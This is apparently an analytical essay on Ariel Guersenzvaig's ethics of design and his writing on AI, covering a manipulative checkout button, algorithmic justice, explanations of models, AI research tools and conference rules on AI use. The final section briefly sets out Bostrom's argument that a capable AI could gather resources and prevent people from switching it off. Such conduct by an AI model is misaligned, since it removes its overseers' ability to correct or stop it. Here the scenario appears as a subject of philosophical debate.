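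In his account, designers can also care without sympathy, because design is part of who they are and they feel damage to it as a personal loss. He calls this self-enactment. *Designing as self-enactment* (Guersenzvaig and Ventura, 2023), a book chapter, returns to the theme of care and responsibility. Self-enactment gives a motive to designers who identify with their profession, but not to those who see it as a way to pay the rent. Guersenzvaig accepts that designers who are certain that work and private life should be separate will find little use for his book. But a wheelchair user who cannot get past a scooter has the same complaint against its designer, whether or not that designer identifies with the profession.

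### The big red button

In Guersenzvaig's most detailed case, a designer called Taylor has to make a big red button for an online shop, labelled "Continue and take advantage of our current promotion". The button takes customers to the next screen but also adds extra items to their basket. A much less conspicuous link lets them continue without the extras.

Under the World Design Organization's code, Taylor should benefit both the client, who wants the button, and the user, whom the button tricks. AIGA's clause on human rights does not obviously apply. A more specific rule could settle the matter. European Union law, for example, lets consumers reclaim extra payments that a shop obtained through a default option they had to reject to avoid paying.

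Taylor could instead add up the consequences. Suppose the button leads 10,000 customers to pay €6 for an unwanted item that cost the shop €3 (the figures are not Guersenzvaig's). The shop gains €30,000. If the item is worth €2 to each customer, they lose €40,000 in total, and the button does more harm than good. If it is worth €4, they lose only €20,000, and the button does more good than harm. Taylor cannot know which figure is right. The button would look much worse if a utilitarian also counted the loss of trust, or asked what would happen if every shop did this. But customers seem to have a complaint about the trick whatever the total.

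Guersenzvaig can explain that complaint. The button is bad design because Taylor would be using design merely to raise revenue, an external good. Some customers may be glad of the promotion, but Guersenzvaig does not count this in the button's favour, because nobody designed it to help them.

Taylor still has to decide what to do, and Guersenzvaig describes four options. Taylor could resign, but Guersenzvaig thinks this is necessary only if such requests keep coming or the harm is great, as it perhaps was when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Taylor could shrug and make the button. Taylor could also object, lose the argument and then make it with the excuse that a professional does what the client pays for. Guersenzvaig criticises both of these last two responses as compartmentalisation, or keeping one's conscience out of one's job. Finally, Taylor could make the button after honest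 reflection, admitting that the reason is to keep a good job. Guersenzvaig says that Taylor would then keep their integrity.

That is the least convincing part of the book. Customers get the same button whether or not Taylor agonised over it. Guersenzvaig suggests that Taylor may have no truly good option, but he doesn't show that this is a real dilemma, since refusing might be hard on Taylor and still be right. Integrity usually means making an effort to live up to one's standards, and giving way can become just as much of a habit when one reflects first.

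Guersenzvaig has a partial reply. He never calls the button good design, and he says that Taylor cannot make too many of them without becoming a designer who manipulates for a living. He expects constancy, the virtue of holding to the same goods over time, to prevent this. A designer who has been honest about the first button may well resist the third, but Guersenzvaig offers no evidence for this and does not say how many would be too many. A plain rule against deceiving customers would give Taylor a clearer answer. Guersenzvaig spends only a few pages on ethical theories based on principles, and rejects them largely because he thinks they motivate people poorly and are ill-suited to open-ended design problems.

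### When the standards are bad

An ethics derived from a practice may share that practice's faults. Guersenzvaig infers the purpose of design from work that designers admire, so if they admire the wrong things, he may infer the wrong purpose.

Guersenzvaig holds that practitioners in a healthy tradition keep arguing about its standards. The architect Mies van der Rohe made "less is more" a motto of modern design, and in 1966 Robert Venturi replied that "less is a bore". Both wanted buildings that help people to live well, but they disagreed about what living well involves. Guersenzvaig also lets people outside a practice judge its standards. Car designers used to favour the power of combustion engines over electric ones, and he says they are revising that standard to fit laws and public opinion. Architects could settle the quarrel about ornament among themselves, but the car designers needed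 outside pressure, so their example shows that a practice can accept correction but not that it can correct itself.

Guersenzvaig's hardest case is the black SS uniform designed by Karl Diebitsch. He allows that one could praise its elegance if one ignored its purpose, but he denies that it was excellent, because that purpose was evil. He is right, but skill in tailoring does not teach anyone that the purpose was evil. He could reply that serving others' flourishing is part of what makes design a profession, so the standard is internal to design. That would not have persuaded a designer in 1930s Germany who thought that the nation was flourishing and that its victims did not count. Designers can refine a moral standard through their work, but they first need some moral judgement from elsewhere.

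### The employed designer

The title of Ventura's (2023) review of the book, *I'm just trying to make a living! real life, design and responsibility*, is the excuse an employed designer is most likely to give. Guersenzvaig takes the problem seriously. MacIntyre distinguished practices from the institutions that house them and supply money and status. A practice cannot last without money and status, but it decays if its members begin to pursue them for their own sake.

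Guersenzvaig thinks designers have more freedom than they suppose, because they can negotiate over what counts as an acceptable solution. In Spain and Italy, designers traditionally answer a client's brief with a "counter-brief". This helps a consultant with a receptive client more than a junior employee whose manager has already decided. He concedes that a designer will hardly flourish in a company that leaves no room for ethical engagement with colleagues and users. Fehér and colleagues also stress the practical limits on designers and discuss critics who want less reliance on good intentions and more attention to power and corruption.

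He may also separate the designer's goods too sharply from the firm's. Designing a chair that a factory can make cheaply and on time takes skill, and many designers enjoy the challenge. The book has no section on designing for manufacture.

Guersenzvaig's best example of employees changing their company's course is from Google. In June 2018, after a campaign by its staff, Google announced that it would not design or deploy AI in areas likely to cause great overall harm, such as autonomous weapons. Management remained free to withdraw the pledge, and Google dropped the part on weapons in February 2025.

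Weapons and AI are otherwise marginal to the book, and neither has an entry in its index. Guersenzvaig includes autonomous weapons in a list of topics that people often debate as isolated dilemmas. He praises Microsoft workers who objected to the military use of an augmented-reality headset, and mentions AI in connection with scooter parking and Twitter's moderation of posts about Covid-19. He does not discuss the principle of discrimination in any of these passages, or argue from the purpose of design to a ban on weapons. He comes a little closer in the interview with Hallimäe, where he says that designers who refuse to design guns see such work as outside their practice, but he does not go on to argue there that all designers should refuse.

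## Machine judgement and generative AI

Guersenzvaig has written about AI mostly with co-authors, most often David Casacuberta, a philosopher at the Autonomous University of Barcelona. One of their papers, published online in January 2018, the same year as the weapons article, concerns software that helps decide who gets a loan or a university place.

### Ethics as trained perception

In *Using Dreyfus’ legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes*, Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig (2018) ask what a machine would need in order to make ethical judgements. They start from the work of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s.

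Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named. A more experienced driver also listens to the engine, and an expert changes gear without thinking about it. In one of the brothers' demonstrations, the chess master Julio Kaplan made a move every five seconds while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers took this as evidence that experts mostly recognise good moves rather than calculate them.

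They thought people learn ethics in the same way. A child begins with the rule "never lie", then learns exceptions, and may become an adult who sees at once what a grieving friend needs to hear. On this account, ethical skill is largely the ability to perceive what kind of situation one is in. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig conclude that symbolic rules and concepts alone cannot give a machine ethical judgement. The machine would also have to make sense of its surroundings and keep redefining the situation from several perspectives, without first reasoning about it.

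A 2018 post on CCCB Lab, the blog of a Barcelona cultural centre, applied Dreyfus's ideas to Facebook's removal of the famous photograph of Kim Phúc, a naked nine-year-old girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The post has a single author, writing as "I", so it is not safe to assume that it gives Guersenzvaig's views. Facebook removed the picture in 2016 because its software had classed it as possible pornography. No rule about how much skin is visible would separate this picture from pornography, because telling them apart requires knowing what a war is and what the child is feeling.

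An objection to hand-written rules, like Sharkey's about defining "civilian", does not apply directly to today's models, which learn from examples. They respond skilfully without consulting a list of rules, and in that respect are closer to Dreyfus's expert than to his novice. The CCCB Lab author thought that statistical methods would fail on the photograph just as rules do, but was agnostic about what machines might one day manage. A general-purpose model in 2026 can recognise the photograph and explain why a newspaper would print it, so the doubt about statistical methods has not held up, at least on this example.

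Dreyfus could still say that people become ethical experts by living with the results of what they do, including regret, and that a model has never had to. If a model judges well anyway, regret may be unnecessary, or the model's judgement may still fail in situations unlike anything in its training data. We can't tell which from good answers about a famous photograph.

The post also raises an objection that better models would not remove. Police in Durham, England, used a program called HART to predict who would reoffend. According to the post, the correlations it used included neighbourhood and school absences. The author argues that such a program would be incompatible with justice even if it were always right, because a court should convict people for what they did and why, not for what correlates with crime. A language model can produce reasons for a verdict, but they may have little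 to do with how it reached the verdict. Dreyfus's expert has a similar problem, because someone who simply sees what to do often cannot explain how. Good judges may rely on this kind of trained perception too, but courts still make them give reasons so that the losing side can challenge them.

### Writing down what "health" means

Guersenzvaig's next proposal with Casacuberta concerns the reasons people have for the choices they make when building a system. Researchers in the technical field of explainable AI try to show how a model reached a result. For an app that records snoring, they might identify the seconds of a recording that raised the user's risk score. That would not explain why anyone thought snoring was worth measuring, or what the designers meant by healthy sleep.

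Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, ask developers to write a justificatory explanation. In this short document, the team explains how it understands the key concepts of its field, how that understanding guided its decisions from defining the problem to releasing the system, and why it thinks those decisions are justified. Developers could add it to a model card, the sheet many already use to describe a model's intended uses and test results.

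A team building a snoring app might define health as normal bodily functioning. Its app would compare users with people of the same age and sex, and warn anyone who stopped breathing more than five times an hour. Another team might define health as the real ability to do what a decent human life requires. It would want to know about users' housing, work and access to good food, and might decide that snoring was the wrong thing to track. The second app would need much more sensitive data, and Casacuberta and colleagues accept that the first is better for privacy. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, which gives a programmer almost nothing to measure. The researchers expect that a team starting from this definition would fall back on whatever stand-in data it could get.

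An obvious reply is that the first team is just being objective. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2022), in *La quimera de la objetividad algorítmica* ("The chimera of algorithmic objectivity"), argue against this. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that learning algorithms are no more racist than the formula y = ax + b. They answer with a payroll program that stores men as 0 and women as 1, and calculates pay for everyone marked 1 as

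Y = X − (X × 10/100).

The formula mentions nobody's sex, and every woman in the firm earns 10% less.

Their main target is the philosopher Christopher Boorse, who tried to define health without value judgements. For Boorse, an organism is healthy if its parts function normally for its reference class, such as people of one sex and age group. Without such classes, almost every newborn would count as ill, because a newborn's heart beats much faster than an adult's. The philosopher Elselijn Kingma asked why sex and age should define a class when "regular smokers" does not. If it did, chronic lung disease might be normal among regular smokers, and so count as healthy. Boorse would reject that class, but Kingma thinks he cannot do so without relying on a prior view of what health is.

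Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta ask whether machine learning could choose the classes instead. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that people have labelled. It could use blood tests, school marks or tax returns, picked at random to keep human preferences out, but somebody must first label each person healthy or ill. That requires the concept the program was supposed to supply. In unsupervised learning, a program groups similar cases without labels, and it might well produce the group "people with a body mass index above 25". In Spain 53% of adults belong to this group, so being overweight is statistically normal there. Doctors define normal weight as a body mass index between 18.5 and 24.9 because they expect more illness and death above that range, not because most people are in it. Anyone who rejects the program's group as a standard of health is again using an idea of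 health that did not come from the program.

This is a good argument against the hope that data alone will define health, but it does not refute Boorse. He could reply that smokers are ordinary people whose lungs smoke has damaged, not a separate biological design, and that this is a fact. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta also cite Ruth Millikan's point that sperm exist to fertilise eggs although some 99% of them never do, so finding a function means looking at evolutionary history. They say this history brings value judgements with it, but which effects natural selection favoured is also a factual question, even if it is hard to answer. Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta have shown that frequency is not enough to define health, but they have not shown that every factual definition must fail. They think machine learning could help medicine a good deal once people have settled on the classes.

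The proposal for documentation depends only on the weaker conclusion: if the data leave important choices open, it is useful to know how a team made those choices. Casacuberta and colleagues imagine a surveillance system that predicts criminal intent from the way people walk. Its makers would have to explain what connects gait to crime, and a reviewer might find that they had no theory.

The proposal is weaker on honesty. *Justifiability and AI*, a later paper, distinguishes a motivating reason, which actually moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which would justify the act. Casacuberta and colleagues want readers of the document to see the reasons that guided the team. Yet they also say it need not matter much if the team came up with those reasons afterwards and acted on others. Invented reasons might justify a decision, but an auditor cannot learn from them what guided it. A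 company that chose snoring because every phone has a microphone could still give heart disease as its reason. This would be harder if the team had to write the document before collecting any data.

The paper also considers the objection that programmers have no training in philosophy. It replies that programmers need only state concepts they must already be using. Some teams may have no such concept because they took over the labels that came with a dataset, though that would also be worth knowing. The paper offers sample documents but no evidence that auditors or patients judge a system better after reading one.

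### Should a machine read the literature?

In June 2023, Guersenzvaig and the computer scientist Javier Sánchez-Monedero published an essay on AI research assistants in Mosaic, a magazine of the Open University of Catalonia. A shorter version followed in an academic journal in 2024. They ask whether researchers should leave the literature review that precedes almost any study to such tools. Their example is Elicit, which took a researcher's question, found about 400 related papers, and summarised the eight most relevant in a table.

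They compare research to farming. Intensive farmers use machinery and fertiliser to get the highest yield, and intensive scientists try to produce as many papers and citations as possible. Extensive farmers accept a lower yield to look after the land and the animals, and extensive scientists want to understand their subject in its full complexity. Intensive scientists see the literature review as a chore that a machine may as well do. When they tried such tools to find research on software said to recognise emotions, they got computer science papers and nothing from psychology or anthropology. Those results would satisfy someone who only needed references but would be useless to someone who wanted to know what an emotion is.

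The essay then distinguishes two kinds of value. A drill has instrumental value, because it makes the hole we need to hang a picture. Enjoying the picture has intrinsic value, and it would be odd to ask what the enjoyment is for. Friendship has both, since a friend may help us move house but would be worth having anyway. Mosaic adds the case of applied mathematicians, who may be working to improve a heating system and still find the reasoning worth doing for its own sake.

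They think reading the literature also has both kinds of value. Researchers learn what others have found and where the gaps are. They also gain a vocabulary, people to admire and disagree with, and a place in a tradition, which changes what they believe and who they are as researchers. This is close to the idea of goods internal to a practice in *The Goods of Design*. Choosing what to read is part of reading the literature. A tool may offer the eight most relevant papers, but the authors ask for whom they are relevant, since researchers work out what matters partly by deciding what to leave out.

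The argument applies even to a tool that makes no mistakes. The authors found Elicit no better than Google Scholar, but they set this aside. Even a user given a perfect list would miss out on making it. They are happy for software to format references and check grammar, although people lose some skill that way, because those skills are not central to research. They want the people committed to research for its own sake to decide which tasks to automate, and not to leave that decision to engineers or to managers interested in publication counts.

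Their comparison with Google Scholar raises a difficulty, because it also ranks papers by an algorithm, yet few researchers feel that it has cut them off from their tradition. Finding papers, choosing among them and reading them are separate tasks. Researchers could let a machine find fifty papers, then choose ten themselves and read those closely. The argument is strong against reading only summaries, but much weaker against automated searching. They accept that extensive scientists could automate parts of the review, but do not say which.

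They also count critical thinking and creativity among the intrinsic goods of a literature review. Both may be valuable in themselves, but we also value them because they lead to better research. If a machine gets better results without the researcher's creativity, the researcher no longer has that second reason to do the work.

The most obvious objection is that other people need the results of research. Suppose an automated review would bring a cancer drug to patients a year sooner (the example is not from the paper). A scientist who insisted on reading everything personally, because the reading was meaningful, would owe those patients a justification for the delay. Guersenzvaig would find it hard to give one, since he holds in *The Goods of Design* that professions exist for other people's well-being. He could reply that medicine also needs researchers who understand the field well enough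 to notice when everyone is asking the wrong question, and that people who stop reading may lose that ability. But this defends reading for its usefulness, so the defence would fail if machines became better at noticing too.

The argument is stronger where nobody is waiting for a cure. Many mathematicians want a proof to show them why a theorem is true, and a correct proof that no human understands would not do that. It would still be a great gain in knowledge, and other people could build on it. So the intrinsic value of understanding is more a reason to study the machine's proof afterwards than to forbid using a machine to find it.

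### Authors on video

Theoretical computer scientists had to deal with this in 2026. STOC, one of their leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027 because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI had made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee worried about too many submissions, a fall in quality, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own papers. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the public list later showed 1,665.

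Authors may use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use. Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the speaker should be visible and may not be AI-generated, though authors may use AI to help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

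That last rule is remarkable because it allows a conference to turn away a correct proof of an important theorem if its authors cannot explain it. The proof stays public, as every submission does, but the authors lose the chance to present it at the conference. The committee avoids most of the conflict between results and understanding by separating the right to publish a result from the right to give a talk about it.

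Guersenzvaig and Sánchez-Monedero wanted researchers themselves to decide such matters, and here a committee of 99 researchers debated the rules and voted. But the committee's reasons are mostly instrumental, since it wants talks that are useful to the audience. The video also tests only what authors understand at the end. Someone could have a model search the literature, find the proof and explain it to them for a week, and then give an excellent talk. Guersenzvaig and Sánchez-Monedero disagree with their critics about whether that person has missed anything important. If the week of explanation left the person able to ask good new questions, they probably didn't miss much.

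Another conference, FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, has relaxed its rules without requiring a talk. In 2026 it banned authors from generating text with language models. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2027 conference allows this if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. An author can take responsibility for a paper without understanding all of it, so FAccT's rule protects less than STOC's.

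### Responsibility, regulation and existential risk

Guersenzvaig's other essays and interviews on technology focus more on who is responsible for machines than on what generative AI can do. *AI as a Design Material* (Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig, 2019) suggests that designers who work with AI produce things with a new level of agency. In a later interview (Guersenzvaig and Hallimäe, 2022), Guersenzvaig qualifies this by separating strong agency, which means making plans and thinking about their consequences, from the weak agency of a table or a robot vacuum cleaner. He says it would be silly to blame the robot if it killed a baby on the floor, or to praise it for a clean room, but one could blame the owner, the designers or the programmers.

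Software agents that now plan and carry out long tasks do not fit neatly on either side of that line. This need not undermine his view of responsibility, because he also thinks blame makes sense only for someone who can appreciate it. The harder problem, which he raises himself, is that large projects involve so many people that it may be difficult to blame any of them. He thinks regulation has greatly reduced it in aviation and the car industry.

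In the same interview he says he favours regulation of design and products. He finds it paradoxical that removing asbestos requires a certificate while writing a program that people use for harassment does not. He still doubts that designers should need a licence, and puts more weight on product liability. He does not comment there on any particular AI law, and it is hard to infer from his general support for regulation which one he would support. *A Conversation About Ethics, Technology, and Design ft. Ariel Guersenzvaig* (2025), a podcast with the design studio SOUR, lists autonomous weapons, healthcare and algorithmic justice among its subjects. His published arguments about generative AI, however, date from 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

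He has been clearer about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Presentación de la sección sobre Inteligencia artificial, datos y objetividad*, an introduction to a group of papers in the Spanish philosophy journal *Daimon*, Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2023) call such talk apocalyptic and class it among "pseudoproblemas" that have no effect at present and distract philosophers from real problems. The real problems they name include software used to decide who gets credit or whom the state investigates for benefit fraud. Their earlier essay on health had linked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence to science fiction in which a perfectly rational machine decides that people are superfluous.

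That summary is unfair to Bostrom, who argues that a very capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off, even if it had no hostility towards them. He may be wrong, but a resemblance to *The Terminator* does not show that. The lack of present effects is also a poor reason for Guersenzvaig in particular to dismiss a danger, since his case for banning autonomous weapons was partly precautionary. He could reply that the weapons were only years away and superintelligence was further off, but that is a forecast about technology, and he and Casacuberta offer no argument for it in either piece.
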